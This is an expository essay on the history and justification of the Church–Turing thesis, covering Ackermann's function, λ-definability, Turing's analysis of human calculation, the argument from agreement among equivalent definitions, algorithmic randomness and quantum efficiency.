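- Following them takes no insight, intuition or ingenuity.

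Logicians interpret "in principle" generously. A truth table, which tests whether a formula is true regardless of which of its component statements are true, needs 2ⁿ rows for n components. A formula with 100 components needs more than 10³⁰ rows, but the method still counts as effective because working out each row is routine. The fourth condition is the vague one, since nobody has said exactly what counts as insight.

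A function is *effectively calculable* if some effective method gives its values. According to the thesis, a Turing machine can compute every such function.

### Why logicians needed an exact definition

In 1928 David Hilbert and Wilhelm Ackermann asked for an effective method for deciding whether any given formula of first-order logic is provable. First-order logic deals with words such as "and", "not", "all" and "some". The method would have to show that "if there is someone who likes everyone, then everyone has someone who likes them" is provable, and that the same sentence with its two halves swapped is not. Hilbert and Ackermann called this *decision problem* the main problem of mathematical logic, and they expected a solution. Logicians already had effective methods for simpler parts of logic, including one that Leopold Löwenheim found in 1915 for formulas that don't mention relations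 such as liking.

If someone had found the method, nobody would have needed a definition of "effective", because people could have read the instructions and seen that following them took no ingenuity. But to show that no such method exists, a logician has to rule out every effective method, including those nobody has thought of. Shagrir (2002) points out in *Effective Computation by Humans and Machines* that a negative answer required an exhaustive account of what people can compute by rote.

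Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorem of 1931 had a similar gap. He showed that certain formal systems for arithmetic, if consistent, leave some statements neither provable nor refutable. But he assumed that the procedure for checking proofs in such a system belonged to a class of functions he had defined exactly. Shagrir notes that before 1936 someone could still hope for a complete system whose proofs people could check by an effective method outside any such class.

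### Ackermann's function

Gödel's class of 1931 consists of the functions we now call *primitive recursive*. They are built up from a few trivial functions, such as adding 1, by calculating each value from the one before. For example, multiplication is defined by m × 0 = 0 and m × (n + 1) = (m × n) + m. Powers, factorials and the sequence of primes are also primitive recursive. Someone who tested the class on familiar functions would have concluded that it contained everything people can calculate by rote.

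Ackermann found an exception, which he published in 1928. In the simpler version that Rózsa Péter later gave, three equations define it:

- A(0, n) = n + 1
- A(m + 1, 0) = A(m, 1)
- A(m + 1, n + 1) = A(m, A(m + 1, n))

Anyone can work out its values by rote. For instance, A(1, 1) = A(0, A(1, 0)) = A(0, A(0, 1)) = A(0, 2) = 3. But the function grows very fast. A(1, n) is n + 2, A(2, n) is 2n + 3, A(3, n) is 2ⁿ⁺³ − 3, and A(4, 2) has 19,729 digits.

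Logicians can prove that every primitive recursive function f stays below one of these rows, meaning that for some fixed m, f(n) < A(m, n) for every n. Suppose A(n, n) were primitive recursive. Then for some m, A(n, n) < A(m, n) for every n. Setting n equal to m gives A(m, m) < A(m, m), which is impossible. So Ackermann's function is effectively calculable but not primitive recursive, and primitive recursion was too narrow a definition of effective calculability, even though it had fitted all the ordinary examples.

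### Church, Kleene and Gödel at Princeton

Church's candidate came from the λ-calculus, a notation he had invented in which everything is a function, including the numbers. The number 3 is the operation of applying a function three times, or λf.λx.f(f(f(x))) in symbols. A function on whole numbers is *λ-definable* if some expression in this notation gives its values by repeated substitution. Adding 1 is easy to define, because it only means applying the function once more.

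Subtracting 1 is much harder, since there is no obvious way to undo an application. Chen (2026) recounts in *Varieties of confluence arguments, part 1* that Church had nearly convinced himself it was impossible when his student Stephen Kleene worked out how to do it at the dentist's in 1932. In a modern version of the trick, we start with the pair (0, 0) and keep replacing (a, b) with (b, b + 1). Doing this three times gives (0, 1), (1, 2) and (2, 3). The last pair starts with 2, which is one less than 3.

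Kleene then tried one function after another and found that he could define every one he thought of. Church began to wonder whether they could define all the effectively calculable functions. According to Wilfried Sieg's *Step by Recursive Step* (1997), Church formulated this as a thesis in February or March 1934.

Kleene later recalled that he first tried to refute the thesis with a diagonal argument. Suppose f₀, f₁, f₂, … is a list of all the λ-definable functions, and let d(n) = fₙ(n) + 1. Then d differs from f₀ at 0, from f₁ at 1, and so on, so it isn't on the list. If people could calculate d by rote, it would be a counterexample to the thesis.

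The same argument does work against the primitive recursive functions, because we can list their definitions mechanically and every definition gives an answer for every input. But many λ-expressions give no answer for some inputs, however long we go on substituting. To calculate d, we would first have to pick out the expressions that always give an answer, and Kleene realised that no effective method could do this. He said he became a supporter of the thesis overnight.

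Gödel, who was visiting Princeton, regarded the proposal as "thoroughly unsatisfactory", according to a letter from Church to Kleene. Church had responded by offering to prove that λ-definability covered any definition Gödel proposed that seemed even partially satisfactory.

Gödel defined a broader class of functions in his 1934 Princeton lectures, developing an idea of Jacques Herbrand's. A function is *general recursive* if a single finite set of equations lets us derive all its values by substituting numbers for variables and replacing equals with equals. Ackermann's three equations are one such set. Gödel didn't claim that this class contained every effectively calculable function, and later said he had not been at all convinced at the time that it covered all possible recursions.

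Church and Kleene proved that the general recursive functions are exactly the λ-definable ones. Church had therefore done what he told Gödel he would do. He announced his thesis publicly in April 1935. Sieg observes that Church now stated it in terms of Gödel's general recursive functions instead of his own λ-definable ones.

### Church's argument and Post's warning

In his paper of 1936, Church proposed to "define" effective calculability as general recursiveness, or equivalently as λ-definability. He thought it counted in favour of the definition that two such different and natural approaches had led to the same functions. He also gave an argument, which Shagrir reconstructs roughly as follows:

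1. A function is effectively calculable exactly when some formal logic can prove each of its values.
2. The rules for taking a step in a proof in such a logic are recursive.
3. So every effectively calculable function is recursive.

The conclusion follows, but the second premise assumes much of what Church wanted to show. Someone who doubted that all effective methods were recursive would also doubt that all effective rules for a single step were recursive. Shagrir says in Church's defence that it is hard to think of a logic whose steps aren't recursive. That is true, but before Ackermann it was also hard to think of a calculable function that wasn't primitive recursive.

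The logician Emil Post objected to Church's word "define". He considered Church's identification a "working hypothesis", and wrote that masking it as a definition "blinds us to the need of its continual verification". If Church was only stipulating what "effectively calculable" meant, nobody could prove him wrong, just as nobody could refute Euler's formula if polyhedra were defined as the solids that satisfy it. But Church also wanted to answer Hilbert's question, and he couldn't do that by stipulation, because the question was about methods that people could actually follow.

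Post was right about Church's wording but slightly unfair to him. Church had offered reasons for thinking that his definition fitted the ordinary notion, which he wouldn't have needed if he had only been introducing a new term.

Post also had his own formalization. He imagined a worker in an endless row of boxes who can mark a box, erase the mark, move one box left or right, and check whether the current box is marked. If a row of marked boxes represents a number, for example, the worker can add 1 by walking right to the first empty box and marking it. Post correctly expected this formalization to be equivalent to general recursiveness. He wanted logicians to keep devising wider formulations and checking whether they reduced to his. He thought that if they always did, the hypothesis would come to resemble a law of nature.

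### Turing's human computer

Turing began work on the decision problem in Cambridge after hearing lectures by the mathematician Max Newman in 1935. Newman recalled saying that a constructive process was "purely mechanical", and perhaps even that a machine could do it. Turing then tried to work out what sort of machine that would be. He didn't yet know about Church's proposal.

A *Turing machine* has a tape of squares, each blank or holding a symbol. The machine is always in one of finitely many states and reads one square at a time. A finite table specifies, for each state and symbol, what the machine writes, whether it moves left or right, and which state it enters next. For example, a machine can determine whether a row has an even number of strokes by moving along it and switching between the states "even" and "odd" at each stroke.

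Turing did not ask his readers to accept that these machines could do everything just because they could do a lot. He started with a person calculating on paper and asked what that person could possibly do in a single step:

1. *The paper.* We can suppose that the person writes in a single line of squares, like a child's arithmetic book cut into strips. Using a whole page is more convenient but doesn't make anything new possible.
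2. *The symbols.* The person can use only finitely many different symbols. If there were infinitely many, some would be too similar to tell apart. This doesn't limit the size of the numbers, because a long number is a row of symbols.
3. *The field of view.* There is a limit to how many squares the person can take in at once. We can't tell at a glance whether a row has fifteen nines or sixteen, so we have to go along it and count.
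4. *The state of mind.* What the person does next depends only on the symbols in view and on their state of mind, for example whether they are carrying a 1. They need only finitely many such states. Turing again argued that if there were infinitely many, some would be so close that the person would confuse them. Anyone who has too much to remember can write some of it down.
5. *The changes.* We can break up what the person does until each step changes at most one symbol.
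6. *The movement.* The person can shift attention only a limited distance in one step. To reach a square further away, they take several steps.

These limits mean that the person can face only finitely many situations. Suppose they use ten digits and a blank, see three squares at a time, and have ten possible states of mind. They could see 11³ = 1,331 different things, which gives at most 13,310 combinations of view and state. Each combination determines one small change, one short movement and one new state of mind. We could therefore write a table of 13,310 lines that determines every step the person takes, however long the calculation lasts and however much paper it fills.

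That table is almost a Turing machine. A Turing machine reads one square at a time instead of three, but it can visit the three squares in turn and use its state to record what they contain, since there are only 1,331 possibilities. It then makes the same change as the person and moves to the same place. A Turing machine can therefore imitate every step, so it can compute any function that the person can.

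Church had assumed in his argument that the individual steps were recursive. Turing explained why they had to be, using facts about eyesight and memory that people could check against their own experience of doing sums. Kennedy (2017) describes this as a shift in how logicians understood calculation by a fixed routine, which they had previously thought of as calculability within a logic.

Shagrir divides Turing's argument into a thesis, that a human computer is subject to the limits Turing describes, and a theorem, that Turing machines can compute anything that someone subject to those limits can. Only the theorem is ordinary mathematics. Turing said that any argument for his thesis had to be an appeal to intuition and was therefore "rather unsatisfactory mathematically".

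### The answer to Hilbert

Church and Turing could now show that Hilbert's method doesn't exist. A modern version of Turing's proof supposes that a machine H can read any machine's table and determine whether that machine would eventually stop if given its own table as input. We could then build a machine D that runs H on a table, then runs forever if H's answer is "it stops" and stops if H's answer is "it runs forever". Given its own table, D would stop exactly if it didn't stop, so H can't exist.

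For any machine and tape, we can also write a formula of first-order logic that is provable exactly when the machine stops. A machine that could tell whether any given formula is provable could therefore do what H was supposed to do, so no such machine exists. We need the Church–Turing thesis to conclude that no person could do it by rote either. Hilbert and Ackermann removed their hopeful sentence about a systematic treatment from the next edition of their book, in 1938.

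### What convinced people?

Copeland and Shagrir (2019), in *The Church-Turing Thesis: Logical Limit or Breachable Barrier?*, list four kinds of argument that Kleene gave for the thesis. Nobody had found a counterexample, the different definitions were equivalent, Turing had analysed human computation, and there were arguments, like Church's, from first-order logic. The first three seem to have persuaded most people, though different arguments convinced different people.

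Kleene was convinced by the failure to find a counterexample, having looked for one himself. Everyone accepts that a person can do by rote whatever a Turing machine does, because they can follow its table of instructions. So a counterexample would have to be a function that people can calculate by rote but no Turing machine can compute. László Kalmár and, more recently, Doukas Kapantais have tried to produce one, but according to Copeland and Shagrir nobody has succeeded.

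A long list of successes is hard to rely on alone, because the primitive recursive functions also looked complete until Ackermann's function turned out not to be one of them. But Kleene had also tried the most obvious general method for finding a function outside a given class, and he understood why it wouldn't work.

The equivalence of the definitions, which Gandy later called *confluence*, impressed Church and Kleene. By the end of 1936 there were four: λ-definability, general recursiveness, Post's boxes and Turing's machines. Turing heard of Church's work while preparing his own paper for publication and quickly proved that their definitions were equivalent. Kleene wrote in his 1952 textbook that arriving at the same class of functions from such different notions strongly indicates that the class is fundamental.

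Gödel had doubts about both λ-definability and his own general recursive functions. A proof that they were equivalent evidently was not enough to persuade him, since both could still have been too narrow. Kleene thought Gödel accepted the thesis only after Turing's formulation appeared.

Kleene was writing in 1981, more than forty years after the event, and said only that it "seems" to have happened this way. But Gödel's own words support him. In the draft of a lecture from the 1930s, Gödel wrote that Turing had established the correct definition beyond any doubt. He later told the logician Hao Wang that anyone who understood the question and knew Turing's definition could not choose a different concept. He also told Wang that before Turing "we had not perceived the sharp concept of mechanical procedures sharply".

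Gödel's change of mind is better evidence than most expert agreement. He had rejected the thesis when Church proposed it, and he had doubted his own definition too, so he wasn't defending that. Deference to a famous name can't explain the change either, because Church was the established logician and Turing was 23 when he submitted his paper. The simplest explanation is that Turing's argument answered Gödel's objection. Gödel had suggested to Church that they might state the generally accepted properties of effective calculability as axioms and work from those. Turing did something very similar without knowing about the suggestion.

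Equivalence may still have played a part in Gödel's thinking. In a 1946 lecture he attributed much of the importance of Turing computability to its being "absolute", meaning that it doesn't depend on the choice of formalism. Chen reads this as an appeal to confluence. But Gödel had already accepted Turing's analysis by 1946, so the remark is weak evidence about what changed his mind.

Church also thought Turing had the better argument, although Church himself had published first. In a 1937 review he wrote that Turing's definition made the identification with the ordinary notion of effectiveness "evident immediately". Turing was more cautious, and called his own analysis "possibly more convincing" than Church's. In 1948 Turing reported that logicians agreed that his machines gave the correct rendering of "purely mechanical". If he was right, logicians settled the question in about twelve years.

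There have been dissenters. *Reflections on Mechanism*, a doctoral thesis, argues that all the classical arguments, including Turing's, have unconvincing aspects, though it adds that generalizations of Turing's work can avoid some of these. Step 4 is an obvious step to question, because nobody has a precise account of what a state of mind is or how to count them. Turing tried to avoid this problem by imagining that the person stops work after every step and leaves a note explaining how to continue. The note, which is just another row of symbols, then replaces the state of mind.

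Students today mostly learn different arguments for the thesis from the one that convinced Gödel. Copeland and Shagrir report that computer science textbooks always give the arguments from equivalence and from the lack of counterexamples, but seldom include Turing's analysis, which Gödel found decisive. So even if a survey found that nearly every computer scientist accepts the thesis, we would learn little about how many of them had assessed that analysis.

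### People, machines and minds

Textbook writers probably leave out Turing's analysis partly because it is about people, while they are interested in machines. Gandy, who had been Turing's student, and Sieg both hold that Church and Turing meant calculation by a human being. Shagrir agrees that this is what the two meant in 1936. Logicians of the time would not have considered the decision problem solved by a machine that could tell which formulas were provable if no person could follow its method even in principle. Church also wrote in his review that a human calculator with pencil, paper and explicit instructions "can be regarded as a kind of a Turing machine".

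But Shagrir argues that the meaning of "effective" has changed since then. Gandy and Sieg explain what Church and Turing were claiming. Shagrir also asks what computer scientists claim when they state the thesis now, and finds that they usually mean computation by any finite machine. One textbook from 2000, for example, explains the thesis by saying that all computers have the same power in theory. If he is right, people have been using one name for two claims, and Turing's argument supports only the older one.

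The mathematician John Conway's Game of Life shows why the argument doesn't carry over to machines. The game is played on a grid of cells, each either alive or dead, and at every step all the cells update at once according to how many of their neighbours are alive. Since the grid can be as large as we like, there is no limit to how many cells can change in one step, whereas a human computer changes one symbol at a time. A person or a Turing machine can still work out the next pattern cell by cell, so the game isn't a counterexample to the machine version of the thesis. But Turing's premises don't apply to it, and there might be other such processes that a Turing machine could not imitate.

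Gandy recognised this, and in 1980 he separately analysed machines in which many parts could change at once. Shagrir finds it ambiguous which machines Gandy meant. He considers three interpretations and concludes that none covers every kind of finite machine.

Physicists and computer scientists have made bolder claims under the same name. In 1985 David Deutsch and Stephen Wolfram independently proposed that a universal computer can simulate any physical system. Copeland and Shagrir say that at the present stage of physics nobody knows whether such claims are true. A discovery in physics could refute them without affecting the 1936 thesis, because people could still compute the same things with pencil and paper.

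Another modern thesis, about speed, is that a Turing machine that can toss coins can efficiently simulate any reasonable kind of computer. Quantum computers may be an exception, because Peter Shor found a way for them to factor large numbers much faster than any method known for ordinary computers. But a Turing machine can factor the same numbers given enough time, so Shor's discovery doesn't contradict the original thesis, which doesn't mention time.

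The thesis also doesn't imply that the human mind is a Turing machine. It covers only work that takes no insight, so it leaves open whether mathematicians can do something else when they discover a proof or choose a new axiom. Gödel thought they could. Cassou-Noguès (2008), in *Gödel and Turing's thesis*, shows from unpublished notes that after 1964 Gödel criticised Turing's definition as an account of all "finite" procedures, and argued that some finite procedures might not be mechanical. In a note from around 1972, he objected to the assumption that a person has only finitely many states of mind. He suggested that the mind keeps developing as we understand abstract concepts better, so the number of its possible states might grow without limit. This was consistent with his earlier praise, because a person following fixed instructions doesn't need to develop new concepts.

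## Does agreement among independent definitions show that they are right?

Turing's analysis convinced Gödel, but textbooks usually rely on the fact that Church, Gödel, Post and Turing started from different ideas and arrived at the same functions. The argument from confluence goes like this:

1. Several people tried to define the same informal concept in different ways.
2. Their definitions turned out to be equivalent.
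3. It would be a strange coincidence if they had all gone wrong in exactly the same way, so they probably all got it right.

Anyone can check the proofs behind the second step. The third step is a guess about why the definitions agree, and people can accept the proofs but reject that guess, as Gödel seems to have done at first.

### What equivalence can be evidence for

As Chen points out, mathematicians use equivalences as evidence for several different conclusions. Some of these don't require any definition to be right, such as the conclusion that a result doesn't depend on how we wrote the problem down.

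Suppose we want to use a computer to find out whether a network of towns has a route that visits each town exactly once. Nobody knows a method that is fast for all large networks. Chen reports a trick for describing the network to the computer, which Udi Boker and Nachum Dershowitz used as a warning. If such a route exists, we always list the towns in the order of the route. The computer then only has to check that each town on the list has a road to the next one, which is quick. The problem looks easy only because whoever wrote the list had already solved it.

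If we get the same result under every reasonable way of describing the network, we can rule out this kind of accident, whether or not we have captured any informal concept. Equivalence also saves mathematicians a lot of work, because they can describe a procedure in ordinary words and trust that someone could turn it into a Turing machine or a λ-calculus expression.

Equivalence can also suggest that a subject is worth studying. Chen (2024), in *Confluence and Classification*, gives an example from set theory. Set theorists separately studied the axiom of determinacy, which is about infinite games, and axioms about enormous infinite numbers called large cardinals. They later found that determinacy leads to a contradiction if and only if the existence of infinitely many large cardinals of a certain kind does. This was a good reason to investigate both further, but not to accept the axiom of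 determinacy in full, since it contradicts the axiom of choice, which most set theorists accept.

The strongest conclusion we could draw from the agreement is that the definitions are correct. That conclusion requires an informal concept that people already have, and some reason to think the definitions all capture it.

Chen compares the Church–Turing thesis with the case for atoms. In the early twentieth century, the physicist Jean Perrin collected 13 ways of working out Avogadro's number, the number of molecules in a standard amount of a substance. The methods relied on very different phenomena, such as the viscosity of gases and radioactivity, but gave similar answers, so Perrin concluded that molecules almost certainly exist.

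But chemists had already found similar agreement about atomic weights by 1860, and some scientists still doubted that atoms were real. Chen follows the philosopher Penelope Maddy in thinking that Perrin needed a different sort of evidence, which he got by following tiny grains suspended in a liquid. The grains moved in the irregular way Einstein had predicted they would if molecules were hitting them. Chen thinks Turing's analysis did something similar for the Church–Turing thesis, because it explained why the definitions agreed.

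Agreement among definitions may be weaker evidence than agreement among experiments. An experiment on radioactivity and an experiment on gases can go wrong for unrelated reasons, so it would be surprising if both gave the same wrong number. The logicians who defined computability in the 1930s all worked from a shared understanding of what a calculation is. If that understanding had left something out, all their definitions could have left it out too.

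### Kreisel's objection

The logician Georg Kreisel raised this objection in 1965, asking of the equivalent definitions, "what excludes the case of a systematic error?" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy). The equivalence proofs show only that the definitions are either all correct or all incorrect.

The equivalence of several formalisms is good evidence against a mistake peculiar to one of them. If Church had missed some functions because of a quirk of his notation, Turing would be very unlikely to have missed exactly the same ones using a machine with a paper tape. Equivalence is much weaker evidence against a mistake that both would have made, for example because of a shared assumption.

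The primitive recursive functions show what such a mistake would look like. Chen describes how Rózsa Péter tried to enlarge this class in the 1930s by allowing more complicated kinds of recursion. One kind lets each value depend on any of the earlier values instead of only the last one, as in the Fibonacci numbers 1, 1, 2, 3, 5, 8, where each new number is the sum of the two before it. Another lets one earlier value of a function go inside another, as in f(n + 1, a) = f(n, f(n, a)). Péter proved that neither gives any new functions. In 1967 Albert Meyer and Dennis Ritchie found the same class again with a simple programming language, in which a program must fix how many times a loop will repeat before starting it.

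Several natural definitions agree on the primitive recursive functions, but people can calculate Ackermann's function by rote, and it isn't primitive recursive. Nobody was misled, because Ackermann had published his function before Péter began, and Meyer and Ritchie were deliberately studying a restricted language. Still, someone who had seen only the equivalences might well have concluded that the primitive recursive functions were all the functions people could calculate. The definitions share a limitation, which is easiest to see in the programming language, where a program can't keep searching for as long as it takes to find something.

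Equivalence by itself is no evidence of truth. The problem of the route through every town is one of thousands of problems, called *NP-complete*, that arise in scheduling, packing and many other areas. A fast method for any one of them would give a fast method for all the others. The claims that each problem has a fast method are therefore all equivalent, and most computer scientists think they are all false.

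Church's case was different because people had independent reasons to believe each definition was right before they knew the definitions were equivalent. The evidence comes from those separate judgments, and the proof of equivalence only shows that they were about the same functions. Kleene presumably gave less weight to the equivalence of several versions of λ-definability because making a small change to Church's notation is hardly a fresh attempt to say what calculation is.

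### How a shared source weakens agreement

A simple model with invented numbers illustrates how much independence matters. Suppose k people each try to define a concept that has one right definition and M tempting wrong ones, counting equivalent definitions as the same.

- With probability c, they all copy one source, which is right with probability r.
- Otherwise they work independently. Each is right with probability r, and anyone who is wrong picks one of the M wrong definitions at random.

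"Copying" here means anything that makes people right or wrong together, such as having the same teacher or making the same assumption. Training on much the same text may have a similar effect on AI models.

The probability that they all agree on the right definition is (1 − c)rᵏ + cr. A person working alone picks a particular wrong definition with probability (1 − r)/M, so the probability that they all agree on a wrong one is (1 − c)M((1 − r)/M)ᵏ + c(1 − r). If we see that they agree, the probability that they are right is therefore

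P(right | all agree) = [(1 − c)rᵏ + cr] / [(1 − c)(rᵏ + M((1 − r)/M)ᵏ) + c]

The argument from confluence is strongest when people never copy each other. Suppose three people each find the right definition with probability r = 0.6, and otherwise pick one of M = 10 wrong definitions with equal probability. They all find the right one with probability 0.6³ = 0.216, and all pick the same wrong one with probability 10 × 0.04³ = 0.00064. So if they agree, they are right 99.7% of the time, even though each is wrong 40% of the time.

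Even a small chance of copying changes the result:

| Number of people who agree | c = 0 | c = 0.01 | c = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| 2 | 95.7% | 94.8% | 87.6% |
| 3 | 99.7% | 97.9% | 86.2% |
| 5 | over 99.9% | 95.4% | 76.5% |
| 10 | over 99.9% | 75.0% | 62.1% |

In the last two columns, adding more people who agree eventually makes us less confident, because it becomes more likely that they copied. Ten people who are each right 60% of the time will all be right only about 0.6% of the time if they work independently, whereas people who copy always agree. So when all ten agree and c is 0.1, there is about a 95% chance that they copied, in which case we have heard from only one source. With three people, the chance that they copied is only about 34%.

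The drop is large only because the people in this example are so unreliable. If each is right 95% of the time and c is still 0.1, the probability that people who agree are right falls only from 99.4% for three people to 99.2% for ten. With either of these values of r, people who agree are at least as likely to be right as one person alone. This is partly because each person is more likely to pick the right definition than any particular wrong one, and partly because the model assumes that the shared source is as reliable as anyone else. A shared prejudice could be less reliable.

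Nobody knows r or c, so we can't use the model to calculate how likely the Church–Turing thesis is to be right. But the model suggests that after the first few definitions, it is more useful to find out how people arrived at them than to collect more. Turing hadn't heard of Church's proposal when he devised his machines, so he can't have copied it. But he and Church both assumed that a calculation is a series of separate steps, each determined by fixed rules. That assumption could be a shared mistake, or it could be part of what we mean by working by rote. We couldn't find out which by collecting more definitions built on it.

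One way to test an assumption is to drop it and see whether anything changes. In 1956 Karel de Leeuw, Edward Moore, Claude Shannon and Norman Shapiro asked whether a machine that tosses coins could do anything an ordinary Turing machine can't. Following the instruction "toss a coin and write down the result" takes no insight, so a positive answer might have been a counterexample to the thesis.

De Leeuw and his colleagues found that tossing coins doesn't let a machine compute any more functions. Suppose a coin-tossing machine gives the right value of a function more than half the time, whatever the input. An ordinary machine can work through all the possible results of the first toss, then the first two tosses, and so on, until the results leading to one answer have a total probability above one half, and that answer must be right. Chen counts this kind of resistance to counterexamples as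 separate evidence for the thesis. This evidence seems more valuable than another equivalent definition, because de Leeuw and his colleagues deliberately gave the machine something that Turing's machines lacked.

### Random sequences

If we toss a fair coin forever, each infinite sequence of heads and tails has probability zero. But a sequence that alternates between heads and tails doesn't look random, and most sequences do. Mathematicians have spent a century trying to define the difference. *Key developments in algorithmic randomness* (Franklin and Porter, 2020) surveys the history.

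In 1919 Richard von Mises proposed that a sequence of coin tosses is random if no gambler can improve their odds by choosing which tosses to bet on. The proportion of heads must settle down to some value, such as one half. It must also settle down to the same value among the tosses picked out by any selection rule, which decides whether to include each toss by looking only at the earlier ones. The alternating sequence (heads, tails, heads, tails, and so on) fails because the rule "bet after every tail" picks out only heads.

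Von Mises didn't say exactly which rules are allowed. If we allow every rule in the mathematical sense, no sequence with half heads is random, because for any such sequence some rule happens to pick out only the heads. In 1940 Church suggested allowing only rules that a person could follow by an effective method, which he could define exactly.

But Jean Ville had already found a deeper problem in 1939. He proved that for any set of selection rules we can number 1, 2, 3 and so on, some sequence satisfies von Mises's conditions, with the proportion of heads approaching one half, even though tails never get ahead. If we keep tossing a fair coin, tails will get ahead at some point with probability 1. So von Mises's definition counts some sequences as random that plainly aren't.

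Per Martin-Löf got around this in 1966 by defining a random sequence as one that passes every statistical test of a certain kind. A test is a series of conditions. The probability that a random sequence meets the first is at most 1/2, the second at most 1/4, the third at most 1/8, and so on. Whenever a sequence meets a condition, a computer must be able to confirm it after seeing finitely many tosses. A sequence fails the test if it meets all the conditions.

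For example, we can test whether every even-numbered toss is heads by making the nth condition "the first n even-numbered tosses are all heads". We can also build a test that Ville's sequence fails. The longer we toss a fair coin, the less likely it is that tails have never been ahead. So for each n we can choose a number N such that the probability of tails never being ahead in the first N tosses is at most 1/2ⁿ, and make the nth condition "tails are never ahead in the first N tosses". Tails are never ahead in Ville's sequence, so it meets every condition and fails the test.

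Two other definitions turned out to be equivalent to Martin-Löf's:

- *Incompressibility.* A computer can print a million heads with a very short program, but for most sequences of a million tosses it can do little better than store the whole list. Leonid Levin and Gregory Chaitin called an infinite sequence random if, for some fixed number b, every program that prints its first n tosses is at least n − b bits long, whatever n is. The programs have to be in a language where no program is the beginning of another.
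- *Unpredictability.* A sequence is random if no betting strategy of a certain kind can win unlimited money on it, starting with £1 and never going into debt. A computer doesn't have to be able to work out the gambler's money exactly, but it must be able to approximate it from below.

Three different ideas about randomness led to equivalent definitions, just as different definitions of computability turned out to be equivalent in the 1930s. Chen quotes a textbook in which Ming Li and Paul Vitányi take this equivalence as evidence that Martin-Löf's definition matches our intuitive idea of randomness. In 1993 Jean-Paul Delahaye proposed a Martin-Löf–Chaitin thesis for randomness, modelled on the Church–Turing thesis.

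But Claus-Peter Schnorr had already objected to Martin-Löf's definition in 1971. Martin-Löf allowed tests where no computer can calculate the probability of each condition and only an upper limit is known. Schnorr thought these tests were not effective enough to matter, and that a sequence should count as random if it passes every test where a computer can calculate those probabilities as accurately as we like. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Chance versus Randomness* reports that he considered his account conceptually more adequate and proposed a rival thesis for it.

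Martin-Löf's and Schnorr's definitions are not equivalent. Schnorr allowed fewer tests, so more sequences pass them all. *Notions and applications of algorithmic randomness* (Vermeeren, 2013) studies a hierarchy of definitions and proves that some imply others and that some are not equivalent.

According to Chen, the philosopher Christopher Porter points out that some rivals to Martin-Löf's definition of randomness also have equivalent versions, and he argues that this undermines the argument from confluence. One stricter definition, called 2-randomness, uses tests that can draw on the answer to Turing's halting problem. We can also define it by incompressibility or by betting, as long as we give the programs and the gamblers the same help. Schnorr's definition also has a version of each kind. So if having three equivalent definitions were enough to show that Martin-Löf was right, it would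 also show that Schnorr was right, and they can't both be right.

A sequence of Chaitin's shows why it is hard to choose. Suppose we write a computer program by tossing a coin for each bit. The probability that the program eventually stops is a definite number, Ω, whose binary digits we can read as heads and tails. Martin-Löf's definition counts this sequence as random. But we have just described the sequence exactly, and a computer can produce better and better approximations to it, though we can never tell how close they are. Someone who thinks a random sequence shouldn't be so easy to describe and approximate might prefer 2-randomness, which excludes it, and there is no obvious way to show that they are mistaken.

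Porter says that the serious candidates for a definition of computability converge on only one class of functions. Other definitions converge on the primitive recursive functions, but logicians could rule that class out because it omits Ackermann's function, which everyone accepts we can calculate by rote. Ville's sequence ruled out von Mises's definition of randomness in the same way. Nobody has found a sequence that rules out either Martin-Löf's or Schnorr's definition, perhaps because our informal idea of randomness isn't precise enough to decide between them.

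The equivalences don't determine how much computing power to allow, but they show that once we decide, passing tests, being incompressible and being unpredictable amount to the same thing. Porter thinks this unifies the definitions and gives mathematicians a good reason to look for similar equivalences elsewhere.

### Efficient computation

An effective method can take too long to be useful. A computer that filled in a billion rows per second would need about 40 trillion years to complete the truth table for a formula with 100 components. At a billion steps per second, a method that needs n³ steps for an input of length n would process an input of length 100 in a thousandth of a second.

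In the 1960s computer scientists began to count a method as efficient if the number of steps it takes on an input of size n is at most some fixed power of n, or a sum of such powers. Such a method is said to run in *polynomial time*. The definition is rough, since a method that takes n¹⁰⁰ steps is useless in practice, but it has the advantage that a method that counts as efficient on one kind of computer usually counts as efficient on others.

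For example, suppose we want to check whether a word of n letters reads the same backwards. A Turing machine with one tape has to go back and forth between the ends of the word, which takes about n² steps. A machine with two tapes can copy the word and compare the copies in opposite directions, which takes only a small multiple of n steps. The machines differ in speed, but both take polynomial time. Chen quotes the claim in Michael Sipser's textbook that "all reasonable deterministic computational models are polynomially equivalent". In a deterministic model, nothing is left to chance.

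The agreement depends partly on which machines count as "reasonable". In 1979 Adi Shamir showed that a machine that could do arithmetic on numbers of any length in a single step could factor large numbers in polynomial time, which nobody knows how to do on an ordinary computer. Computer scientists don't treat this machine as a counterexample, because its numbers can double in length at every step, and no real device could write down so many digits so quickly. That is a good reason to exclude it, but if they had excluded it only because it disagreed with the other models, the agreement would have been worthless as evidence, like de Jonquières's defence of Euler's formula.

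The remaining models all assume, as classical physics does, that the machine is in one definite state at each step. If it tosses coins, it may take any of several paths. The probability of an answer is the sum of the probabilities of the paths that lead to it, so adding another path can never make an answer less likely.

In a quantum computer, each path to an answer has an *amplitude*, which can be negative. We add the amplitudes and then square the result to get a probability, so two paths to the same wrong answer can cancel out. Shor's method for factoring uses this to make wrong answers unlikely.

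So the classical models may all have been wrong in the same way about which problems computers can solve efficiently. Kreisel worried about exactly this kind of error, but nobody has proved that it happened:

| Claim | Status |
|---|---|
| Turing machines can compute every function that quantum computers can, given enough time | Proved |
| An ideal quantum computer can factor numbers in polynomial time | Proved by Shor in 1994 |
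| Quantum computers sometimes need far fewer questions to find a hidden pattern in a "black box" that only answers questions | Proved by Daniel Simon in 1994 |
| No classical computer can factor numbers in polynomial time | Conjectured |
| Quantum computers can solve some problems in polynomial time that classical computers can't | Conjectured |

Simon's result doesn't prove either of the last two claims, because a classical computer that could look inside the box might solve the problem faster. The last claim would also be very hard to prove. A classical computer can simulate a quantum one with a reasonable amount of memory, although the known methods take far too long. Proving the last claim would therefore also prove that some problems can be solved with a reasonable amount of memory but not in polynomial time, which people have tried to prove for decades without success.

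Factoring is thought to be hard for classical computers mainly because many clever people have looked for a fast method and not found one. There is better evidence that NP-complete problems are hard. Chen quotes Scott Aaronson's argument that computer scientists have found thousands of NP-complete problems and thousands of problems they can solve in polynomial time. If even one problem had turned up on both lists, all the NP-complete ones would have a fast method. Here the equivalences do add to the evidence, because everyone who failed to find a fast method for scheduling also failed to find one for packing. But nobody has shown that factoring is NP-complete, so it could be easy even if those problems are hard.

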